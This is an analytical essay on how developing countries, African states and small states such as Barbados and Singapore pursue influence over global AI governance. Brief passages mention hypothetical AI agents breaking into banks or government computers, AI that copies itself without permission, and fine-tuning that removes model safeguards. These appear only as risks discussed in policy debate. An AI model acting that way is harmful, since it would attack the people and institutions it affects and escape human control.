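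In the Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 delegations, two-thirds of those that spoke, raised AI. The figure shows how much attention AI received but not what the speakers wanted, since it counts praise for AI tutors and fears of extinction alike. Rahman told the delegations that AI governance must respond to the needs of developing countries and "prevent a new divide," according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

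### Catastrophe in a different chamber

While the Assembly was holding its debate, the Security Council met on September 23, 2026 to discuss safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, which the G77 had left out. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus on these risks. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

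France called the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Barrot argued that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and he urged governments to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador replied that each state should decide on its own controls. The Chinese journalists 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported both speeches in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The American and Chinese delegates also disagreed about what the UN should do. Both countries have a veto, so the Council could not bind either against its will.

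Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, where governments discuss AI mostly as a matter of development. They hold only some of the Security Council's fifteen seats and, apart from China, none of its vetoes. If the Council becomes the main place for discussing an AI catastrophe, most of the countries that would suffer from one will not have a seat. The G77 may have made this more likely by treating AI as a development issue, but this is uncertain because France could have called the meeting whatever the group had said in July.

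The advisory body wanted governments to share information about serious AI incidents through the Dialogue, especially incidents that national agencies could not handle. Two years later, Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, Xinhua reported. The United States and China had meanwhile reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. An agreement between the two main AI-producing states could prevent a disaster that harms everyone, but Kenya is not part of it and might learn of a dangerous accident only when one of the two chose to announce it.

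### A vote that divided the group

In late November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on the civilian uses of AI in development. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the draft was meant to widen developing countries' access to AI and prevent a monopoly by chosen states or companies, according to a Russian state media report by Алешин (2026), *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*.

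Much of this could have come from a G77 speech, but the committee approved the draft by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). At least fifty G77 members did not vote for it, even if every vote in favor came from the group. The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies. The European Union saw it as an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

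Cuba repeated in the debate that developing countries must have a real role in creating AI and making the rules. Mexico voted in favor but wanted the committee to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poor countries would need to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

The vote shows that the G77's agreement is shallow. Its members will all sign a statement asking for support, but they split when a resolution forces them to choose between larger powers. The vote does not show that developing countries have changed their minds about AI and development. Some may have distrusted the sponsor, or not wanted to annoy the Americans and Europeans over a text that would bring them nothing.

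### What they have obtained

The table compares four of the advisory body's proposals from 2024 with the position in late 2026.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | 40 members, a three-year term and a first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | One meeting in 2026 and one due in May 2027, with none authorized after that |
| Network for building capacity | Governments have nominated centers in more than twenty countries |
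| Global fund for AI | Proposed at $3 billion, but not yet in operation |

Developing countries have been most successful in getting the measures that cost least, a panel of experts and a two-day conference. The fund would need substantial money, and progress on it has been very slow.

Guterres published his report on voluntary financing, document A/79/966, in August 2025. In February 2026 he called for a $3 billion fund in a speech at an AI summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). Divided equally among 130 countries, that is about $23 million each, which could train a good number of officials and engineers and buy some shared computing time but would not come close to paying for a frontier model. Even a fully financed fund would therefore leave the G77 far from the power to shape AI that it says it wants.

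In July the G77 and the South Centre both said that governments had yet to arrange the financing, and neither named a country that had pledged any. The fund was still only a proposal in September, according to *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026). Voluntary funds often struggle to attract pledges because a government that refuses to contribute breaks no promise. The G77 made its request easier to accept by not claiming that governments owed the money, but this also left it with few arguments to use with a government that prefers not to pay.

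### Whether the seats are worth having

Critics can fairly say that developing countries have gained seats in bodies that have no power to decide anything. The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize its evidence. The Dialogue has no authority to make rules. OpenAI and Google can train and release models even if delegates in Geneva object. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, adds that the UN is slow. Many of its procedures date from the age of telegrams, and AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. Ressa, who helps to lead the panel, seemed to share some of these doubts. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that, before the Geneva meeting, she said the UN could provide a joint answer to AI but asked whether its member states would act.

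Many governments also cannot make full use of the seats they have. Schoemaker describes delegations without the expertise to follow a technical negotiation, ministries that cannot work out a position and governments that cannot afford to send anyone. Zambia complained about this in November. This problem is the G77's best argument for putting capacity first, because a government gains little from voting on a proposal it doesn't understand.

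Defenders of the UN reply that forums without legal power can still change what governments do. Schoemaker points to the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of national economies and to the UN's human rights reviews, in which governments examine one another's records. He argues that such reviews have changed governments' behavior even though they cannot compel it. Schoemaker works for the UN's university and so has some interest in the UN's success, but the examples are real. They are less encouraging as precedents for frontier AI, because a government reviewed for its AI policy would have to control the companies that build the models. The American government has chosen to rely largely on those companies' voluntary cooperation.

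The United States appears to take the UN's influence more seriously than the critics do. In 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. Its delegation warned of a path toward "a global governance regime," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States might not have bothered to change its vote if it thought such texts would never matter. But it may have objected on principle. Its opposition is also a reason to doubt that the UN will get much more power soon.

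Schoemaker's stronger argument is that the alternatives are worse for weak countries. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, minerals and other supplies for AI. Each group chooses its own members, and Schoemaker argues that a country with nothing to trade has to accept whatever terms it gets.

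Several developing countries have joined the American-led group Pax Silica anyway. Tanner and colleagues report that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama all signed up in June 2026. El Salvador did so less than two weeks before its ambassador opened the UN's Dialogue. Joining was sensible. Panama was useful to the American supply chain, and within days, in July, the State Department offered up to $50 million for a project to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

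Malawi has little that an AI company urgently needs, and no strong forum outside the UN would give it an equal voice. That leaves it with a weak forum at the UN, which is also temporary. The General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the Dialogue, on May 3 and 4, 2027, in New York, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact the same year. Schoemaker warns that they could set the review's scope in a procedural decision that hardly anyone is watching, and a narrow review would exclude the groups led by Washington and Beijing.

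## African positions on the risks and benefits of AI

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers adopted in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024, is mainly a plan for development. African governments want AI to improve farming, health care, education and public services, and they want Africans to build more of it. They would also like most of the money to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls what it builds.

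### What the African Union agreed

The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, which ends in December 2026, the African Union (AU) and its members were supposed to write rules and national strategies, train officials and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start only in 2028. The AU also planned several new institutions:

- an advisory board to help governments with research and regulation
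- an ethics board to review proposals for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies
- a center of excellence on AI safety and security, and an annual conference on the same subject
- an expert group on AI, peace and security
- a regional fund for responsible AI

The ethics board would review applications from research groups rather than regulate frontier AI. A company training a model in California would have no reason to apply.

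About six of the strategy's 63 pages, in two passages, deal directly with risk, and another four cover regulation. The risks include biased decisions, lost jobs, illegal surveillance, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The AU also worries about carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste from data centers. For security threats, it relied on a British government paper that covers cyberattacks, fraud, images of child sexual abuse, fake media and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and military systems.

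People already suffer most of these harms, but one passage describes something closer to a catastrophe. An AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, a government puts its forces on alert in response, and its rival does the same, which confirms the fears of both. Between nuclear powers, this could kill millions of people, although the AU did not extend its example to that case.

The phrase "existential risks" appears once, on page 58, where the AU recommended that its executive body, the Commission, lead Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI." The AU did not define the phrase. The actions listed under the recommendation are to train diplomats, agree on common positions before major meetings and publish information about events. African governments therefore accepted existential risk as a subject that Africans should help discuss,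 which is more than the G77 did in July 2026. But they took no view on how large the risk is or what anyone should do about it.

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the African Union's human rights commission came closer to expressing the fear that humans could lose control of AI. It called on African governments to maintain human control over AI and wanted this duty to become a human rights principle.

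### What has followed

Member states are responsible for most of the work, and they have been slow. Six African countries had their own AI strategies when the AU adopted the continental one. Fewer than a dozen had comprehensive strategies in 2025, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). News Trends reports that the AU has a five-year implementation plan to help the rest.

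The formal theme of the AU's summit in February 2026 was water, according to Digital Watch's *African Union Summit 2026* (2026), and AI was not the main business. But African leaders presented a ten-year strategy for science, technology and innovation, along with plans for education and vocational training, according to Capital Ethiopia's *The Continental Strategy Shifts focus to green and digital economy by 2034* (2026). They also chose air transport and "new technologies" as the AU's theme for 2027.

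Two months later, on April 16, ministers on the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, discussed AI in Addis Ababa (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In their communiqué, the African Union (2026) asked member states to implement the continental strategy faster, including by writing national strategies. By then, the continental strategy's first phase was about two-thirds over, and national strategies were supposed to be among its earliest results.

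African countries have had less success raising money for AI. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which 52 countries signed in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, promises that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital (AI Expo Africa, 2025). That would be about $41 per person in Africa. But the declaration does not commit any government to a particular sum, and The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, described the $60 billion as an ambition.

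By January 2026 the fund was still "largely on paper," News Ghana reported. Governments had not settled who would contribute or when, so probably nobody had paid in much. They had also missed their own deadlines for choosing the members of the Africa AI Council, which was meant to oversee the fund. A Senegalese official had warned in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next AU summit because the governance arrangements were unclear. A Moroccan official was more hopeful, pointing out that the cost had at least been worked out.

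Debt and infrastructure needs help explain why the money is missing. African public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than twenty countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. AI depends on infrastructure such as electricity, but Africa spends between $68 billion and $100 billion less on infrastructure each year than it needs to. The entire AI fund would not cover one year of that shortfall.

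In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme also started an initiative to raise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). That is at most $250 per job, which suggests that the job target is far too optimistic. The countries of the East African Community have promised a regional AI fund, iAfrica reports. All of these schemes will probably approach the same donors and banks.

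Some help has arrived in a more usable form. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi (2026) lists a commitment of 1.5 million GPU hours to 130 African innovators, through Amazon, Microsoft and the Italian computing center Cineca. (A GPU is the chip used to train and run most AI models.) That equals about 170 chips running for a year, which is enough for a team to build a good translation tool for an African language, but frontier companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips at once.

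### Nigeria, South Africa and Congo

African governments agree that they want more AI, but they differ on its dangers and on who should make the rules. Vice President Shettima, delivering a statement from President Bola Tinubu, told the General Assembly that Nigeria refused to give up its future to paranoia. Tinubu objected to letting the risk of AI decide policy. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, he conceded that AI could be used "to wage war" but said it could also transform health care, education, farming and government.

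South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules for both the development and the deployment of AI. South Africa can write its own rules for deployment, such as how a South African bank uses a model, but a stake in the rules for development would give African states a say in how OpenAI trains one.

In the General Assembly, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the UN's Global Dialogue and its proposed capacity fund. In the Security Council's session on AI, Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner complained about developing countries' lack of authority over AI rather than about its dangers. She said that these countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users," Dunya News reported, and added that they should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing.

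Economic interests probably explain part of the difference. AU commissioner Lerato Mataboge said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of the funding for African AI startups in the first quarter of 2025, according to News Ghana. Nigeria has startups that build products on foreign models and could suffer if fear of a catastrophe led governments to restrict those models. Congo has few such companies but has very large cobalt reserves.

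### What minerals can buy

The minerals argument has two versions. The first is that, in fairness, the countries that mine the minerals used in AI hardware should get more than the price of the ore. The second is that if AI companies cannot do without African minerals, African governments have the power to set conditions for selling them.

Congo looks well placed to use the second argument, because few poor countries have as much influence over a world market. It mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, a far larger share than Saudi Arabia has ever had of the world's oil. In 2025 it stopped cobalt exports for several months and then imposed quotas, and the price more than doubled.

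Most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for cars and phones, so AI companies are not its main customers. Data centers use some in their backup batteries, and chips contain tiny amounts. A company spending billions of dollars on a data center would hardly notice if cobalt became ten times as expensive, and it could buy batteries that contain none. Most of the refining happens in China, and Chinese companies own large stakes in Congo's biggest mines. A Congolese embargo on cobalt exports would therefore hurt Chinese refiners and carmakers long before it delayed an American training run. It would also hurt Congo, which depends on mining for most of its export income.

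Other African minerals have similar limits. South Africa produces most of the world's platinum, some of which goes into hard disks, but car exhaust systems use much more. Tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components, may be a better candidate, because Congo and Rwanda together mine around half of the world's supply. But they would have to act together, and Congo accuses Rwanda of backing rebels who smuggle its minerals across the border. Congo does not appear among the signatories of the Kigali declaration, probably because of its conflict with Rwanda, which hosted the summit. News Ghana, however, counts Congo as a signatory.

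The Netherlands has much stronger leverage than countries that mine cobalt, because a competitor would need many years to learn to make ASML's chip-printing machines. When cobalt costs too much, buyers look for other mines or other materials.

Global Voices' *The AI divide* gives a different reason for pessimism. African governments often lack the expertise and negotiating power to get good terms for what they own. The article compares minerals with oil in Nigeria, Angola and Gabon, where foreign companies supplied the expertise and kept much of the revenue. Governments can gain expertise, but some have more urgent priorities. In 2025 Congo's president offered the United States access to minerals in return for help with security because his country was dealing with a war. A government in that position is unlikely to use its bargaining power to influence AI standards.

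South Africa's version is more modest and more promising. Lamola tied AI to "beneficiation," or processing minerals at home instead of exporting raw ore. A government can require local processing as a condition of a mining license, which brings in factories and tax revenue. African countries might well use their minerals to get these benefits, and perhaps a data center or two, but they are very unlikely to gain influence over how companies train frontier models this way.

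### Whether bystanders can shape the outcome

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), researchers at Kenya's ILINA Program, had already argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that developing countries have other kinds of influence. They took it as plausible that AI far beyond human ability could cause a global catastrophe, and asked who could help prevent one. They thought it was a mistake that most research on this question covered only the United States, China and Europe, because safety rules are only as effective as the weakest rules in any place where someone can build a dangerous system. They described four kinds of influence, some of which have held up much better than others.

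Companies can train a model far from their headquarters, so a country that hosts their data centers could inspect the buildings, check who is renting the machines and make companies report large training runs. In 2023 a ten-megawatt site seemed large enough to train the most capable models, and Abungu and colleagues had reason to think Amazon's site in South Africa qualified. Frontier companies now build sites around a hundred times that size. According to News Ghana, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data center capacity, and about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. Hosting data centers could now give India this kind of influence, since Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans there for more than a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts), but not any African country. Even India's influence is limited, because a company that dislikes the inspections can train its next model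 elsewhere.

Much of the human feedback used to train AI models comes from workers in low-wage countries, who rate the models' answers. Sama, an American firm that OpenAI hired to help make its models less harmful, reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise the minimum wage for this work and tax the industry more heavily, which would make advanced AI more expensive to build.

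There are good reasons to pay these workers more, but the proposal is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. Their feedback is partly a safety measure, so if it becomes more expensive, a company might use less of it and release a model that behaves worse. The company might also move the work to another country or let AI models do the rating, as developers increasingly do. The three researchers acknowledged that rich companies might just pay the higher cost, and that their point would "dissolve" if developers found a better method that did not need people.

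Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. Other people can then fine-tune them, meaning they train them a little further, and this can remove the safeguards. Fine-tuning now needs much less hardware than it used to. One technique the researchers describe cut the memory needed to fine-tune a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. They wanted governments to require risk assessments from anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced models, and official approval before anyone releases a risky one.

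This claim has held up better as a description of the danger than as a claim about influence. Companies, many of them Chinese, continue to publish powerful models, and a small team in Nairobi could modify one. Kenya could punish a Kenyan who does this, but it could not stop someone in another country from doing the same with the same files. Kenya could demand little in return for passing a law against it, because the law would cover only one of nearly two hundred countries.

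Developing countries have changed international agreements before, even when they had little of the technology involved. Abungu and colleagues point to the nonaligned states, which pushed for a fairer review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to the principle of differentiated responsibilities in climate law. They also cite South Africa, which built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then became an influential advocate for disarmament.

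Votes are the only resource on this list that African countries have in quantity, with 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. The AU is also a member of the G20, a group of large economies, and Britain plans to make AI a central subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027. But votes matter only if there is an agreement to vote on, and the United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI. South Africa's nuclear history is also a discouraging comparison, because the country had influence partly from having given up its own weapons, and no African country has a frontier model to give up.

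Abungu and colleagues thought that how governments talk about a technology could matter as much as how they vote. India and others had argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and this shaped the climate negotiations. The three researchers asked what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. Nigeria came close to making that claim in a 2026 speech. If most African governments took that position, their votes would make a treaty to slow frontier AI harder to achieve, and the influence that the researchers hoped to use for safety could easily work against it.

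The argument is stronger for India and Singapore, its two main examples, than for Africa. In the 2023 ranking of national AI capacity that the researchers used, Singapore came third, while South Africa came 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd and last. African governments can do useful things to reduce the risk, and they should do them without waiting for permission. But their power is mostly to avoid making matters worse, so they have few ways to make an American company change its plans.

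### Present harms and future catastrophe

Some African researchers think the attention to catastrophe is itself a problem. The best-known critic is Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States. In March 2023, a large group of researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because of the danger of losing control. Gebru and three co-authors replied that talk of hypothetical future risks distracts people from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

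The workers in Kenya illustrate her point. Some of them read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse all day so that a chatbot would not repeat such things to its users, most of whom lived in richer countries. People who talk about AI safety often mean the safety of those users or of humanity in general, and seldom that of the workers. Many Africans share the suspicion behind this criticism. Participants at a 2025 conference on AI in Africa repeatedly asked who truly benefits, according to Global Voices.

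Critics of the focus on extinction risk worry that it takes time away from problems such as biased lending software, because a ministry with a handful of AI specialists cannot work on everything. They also worry that companies gain from the fear. A company that warns its technology could become dangerously powerful makes its product sound impressive, and it can present itself as the only organization competent to manage the danger.

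Concern about catastrophe has so far shown little sign of crowding out other issues in African policy. The AU's strategy mentions existential risks once and has dozens of pages on jobs, data, languages, women's rights and schools. If anything, these subjects have crowded out catastrophe. The critics could fairly answer that they were talking about rich countries, which have the money and the regulators. But funding for work on catastrophe has not gone to Africa at the expense of other African causes either. Abungu and colleagues noted that Open Philanthropy, then by far the largest funder in the field, preferred to hire AI policy specialists who knew the United States, the European Union, Britain or China.

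The second worry is more serious, because companies do have an interest in shaping the rules, and the executives who warned the Security Council about frontier AI also sell it. That interest doesn't show that their warnings are false. The sensible response is to get evidence from people the companies don't pay. To do that, African governments would need their own testing centers or access to someone else's.

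Those who worry about catastrophe also reply that Africans have more reason than most to care about it, since poor countries are less able to recover from one. Many measures address both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. The AU's strategy includes public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of any incidents and a way for people to complain. Such a register could reveal both a lender's AI system that rejects women and an AI agent breaking into government computers.

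Widening access to AI and preventing a catastrophe still conflict in some cases. Publishing a powerful model helps a Kenyan startup that can't afford to train one, but it also helps anyone who wants to remove the model's safeguards. An African government should want more such models if it cares more about present exclusion than about catastrophe, and fewer otherwise. The AU's strategy gives member states no guidance on how to choose.

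## Small states and the example of the climate campaign

The complaint applies most clearly to small states. Nigeria can offer AI companies a large market and Congo can offer cobalt, but Barbados has about 280,000 people and nothing that these companies need. If every Barbadian paid $20 a month for a chatbot, the total would be about $67 million a year, a small sum for a frontier company. Barbados has had almost no part in building frontier AI, but an engineered pandemic could reach it as easily as it could reach California.

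Small countries are also fragile, even when they are fairly rich. A government the size of Barbados's may have only a handful of people who can investigate a cyberattack, and one attack on a bank or a port could disrupt much of the economy. Poverty makes this worse. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited figures of 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

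A few small places have gained from AI, but most small islands have not. Singapore has a strong AI industry, and Anguilla, a British territory of about 16,000 people, happens to own the internet suffix ".ai," which earned it about $32 million in 2023.

### Barbados asks for a say and a switch

At the General Assembly in September 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape," as Jahangir and Hendrix recorded. She did not ask for a veto or for compensation. Her argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is, so a government that fears AI and one that mainly wants more of it can both accept it. But an "opportunity to shape" the rules is easy to grant, and AI-producing states could say that the UN's two-day Dialogue in Geneva already provided one.

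Mottley has made this case for years. In 2023 she asked for a regulatory framework for AI and said that few people were focusing on it, according to a United Nations summary of her speech. In 2025 she argued that the survival of small states depends on a rules-based international system (UN News, *Prime Minister of Barbados calls for defence of rules-based world order*, 2025).

She made more specific demands on November 23, 2026, when Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier company should compensate the victims when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in a crisis. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and added that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale."

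A kill switch would be useful if, for example, a model that Barbadian hospitals rely on began giving dangerous advice. It would not stop an agent attacking the bank from a server abroad, because Barbados would not have bought that agent. Barbados also has little power to insist on conditions when the seller can do without the sale. President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued at the same summit that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before entering a market. European governments could probably enforce that, since few companies would give up hundreds of millions of customers. Barbados's best hope may be that larger markets impose conditions that protect it too.

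The summit produced no binding rules. Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. But Gill had said beforehand that it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation." Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. This would help Barbados test the AI it buys, but would not oblige any American company to change how it trains a model.

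The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, much as the G77 had done in July. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. A small state had put loss of control on the agenda of its own summit, but most of the practical proposals concerned access to AI.

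### Singapore and the Forum of Small States

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Instead, he thought countries needed common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye had asked for a UN convention on AI four days earlier.

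In 1992, governments adopted a framework convention on climate change. In this kind of treaty, countries first agree on general aims and a schedule of meetings, then negotiate specific duties in later agreements. This makes it easier for reluctant countries to join, since they promise little at the start, but it is slow. The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the convention.

Balakrishnan's general argument resembles Mottley's. He said that countries of every size do better in a world governed by rules than by "hard, crude power," according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). In October he called for a compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community, in which small states would have a say. But one of his aims was to "accelerate the pace of technology," quoted in CNA's *Small states must have say as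 world shapes new compact* (2026). Singapore expects to benefit from AI, so it wants safeguards that let development continue.

Singapore can also reach other small states through the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group it founded in 1992 for countries with fewer than about ten million people. The forum has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. In September 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states, which collects members' experience of adopting AI, training people and managing risks at home. The playbook could save a small ministry a lot of work, but it offers no way to influence the companies that build frontier models. The forum's members consult one another but don't vote as a bloc.

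At the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, Balakrishnan called Singapore "a tiny city state" and warned that an AI incident could cause misunderstandings between states and even war. Guatemala's foreign minister, speaking soon afterward, went further. According to the UN transcript, he suggested that the Council consider red lines against AI that improves itself, copies itself without permission or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Guatemala has about 18 million people, too many for the forum, but it is as far from building frontier AI as the forum's members are. Its proposal shows that a developing country can be specific about catastrophe when it speaks for itself.

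### The call from Finland and Norway

The broadest statement by governments on controlling frontier AI came from two rich northern countries. Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published, on September 21, two days before the Security Council met to discuss loss of control. The signatories wanted three things:

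- Companies should write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

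The third proposal, an institution that could verify what companies are doing, is the most ambitious, and it would give Barbados information it cannot get by itself. But the signatories promised only to "explore" the idea, and they did not specify what would happen to a company that refused to be tested. They wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they did not ask for a pause or for payment to the countries that bear the risk.

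Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of the twenty belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A broader definition of developing countries would add Kazakhstan and Türkiye, making seven. Bahrain, Singapore and the Emirates are wealthy, so only Kenya and South Africa resemble the countries the G77 usually speaks for. Neither the United States nor China signed, and no Caribbean or Pacific island country was on the original list. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

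African governments have mostly discussed AI as a question of development, so Kenya's and South Africa's signatures matter. Both were willing to sign a warning about frontier models when it came with a promise not to leave them behind. The Netherlands may be the most useful signatory, because ASML's chip-printing machines give it more influence over AI companies than a hundred small states could get by voting. So far, the call does not commit the Dutch government to use that influence.

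### How the islands gained influence on climate

Small islands had few advantages in the climate negotiations either. They produce well under 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, so they could not solve the problem by cutting their own emissions. No large economy depended on their trade. In 1990 they formed the Alliance of Small Island States, which now has 39 members. A small committee called the bureau helps run the UN climate conferences, and the alliance won a reserved seat on it in addition to the seats for the world's five regions. In 1994 the alliance submitted the first draft of a protocol that would have made rich countries cut their emissions.

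The islands benefited from the way the UN climate talks work. Governments there never agreed on how to vote, so they take most decisions by consensus, and nearly forty countries that object together are hard to ignore. The islands also got help from outside experts, including lawyers in London who helped them draft proposals. The islands' campaigning helped put the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement and later helped create a fund for loss and damage.

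They also turned to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2011 Palau tried and failed to get the General Assembly to ask the court about responsibility for climate harm. A group of law students in Vanuatu took up the idea in 2019. Vanuatu's government adopted it two years later and spent months persuading other countries to support it. In March 2023 the Assembly sent the question to the court by consensus, with more than 130 countries as co-sponsors.

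The court answered unanimously in July 2025 that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and the rest of the environment. This duty of due diligence requires a state to do what it reasonably can, given its means and the seriousness of the danger, but not to succeed. The duty comes partly from customary law, so it binds even a country that has left the climate treaties. A government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies.

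A state that breaches the duty must stop, and may have to make reparation by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. The injured country must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. The court thought this was possible for climate change, though harder than for pollution from a nearby factory, and held that a state can be responsible for its own part in harm that many states caused together. It did not name any country in breach or set an amount of compensation. An advisory opinion is not binding, but other courts and negotiators can rely on it.

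These are remarkable results for countries with so little power. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, and the sea is still rising. The islands have changed what the law requires much more than what large countries do. If small states had the same success on AI, they could win a favorable legal opinion while the danger continued to grow.

### What AI has in common with climate change

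Five conditions helped the islands: emissions that anyone could measure, scientific findings that most governments accepted, visible harm, a united bloc and enough time to wait.

A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so scientists can estimate how much each country has contributed. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but two models trained with the same amount can pose very different risks if one has better safeguards. Nobody can say what share of the world's catastrophic AI risk comes from Google, for example. Blame for an AI disaster might still be easier to assign than blame for climate change, because nearly every country has contributed to climate change, while investigators could perhaps trace an AI disaster to one model, one company and one government that had failed to regulate it.

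The climate campaign also had an accepted authority. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The UN's panel on AI is much younger, and the United States voted against its membership. The larger obstacle is that researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers, a large share but not a consensus, thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

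The islands drew much of their moral force in the climate campaign from harm that people could see. In 2021 Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, recorded a speech to the UN climate conference standing knee-deep in the sea, where there had once been dry land. Mottley, speaking about AI, had to use a hypothetical bank robbery. Real incidents, such as the break-in at an Australian health database, have not destroyed anyone's home. A small disaster would make the case for rules much stronger. But while the sea rises slowly enough for its first victims to warn everyone else, the worst AI disasters might happen without a smaller one first.

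Time may be the most serious difference. The court's opinion came 35 years after the islands formed their alliance. Few people who worry about frontier AI think they have that long, and Guterres asked for a framework within a year. Small states can save some time by copying existing climate institutions, but the slow part was persuading large countries, and nobody has found a way to do that faster.

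### Whether small states share an interest

Small states would also need to agree with one another. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that countries in the Global South differ too much to become a single force in AI governance. They sort countries by what each government mainly wants and by capability, which includes computing power, research, capital, skills and regulation. They consider capability more important because it limits the policies a government can realistically choose.

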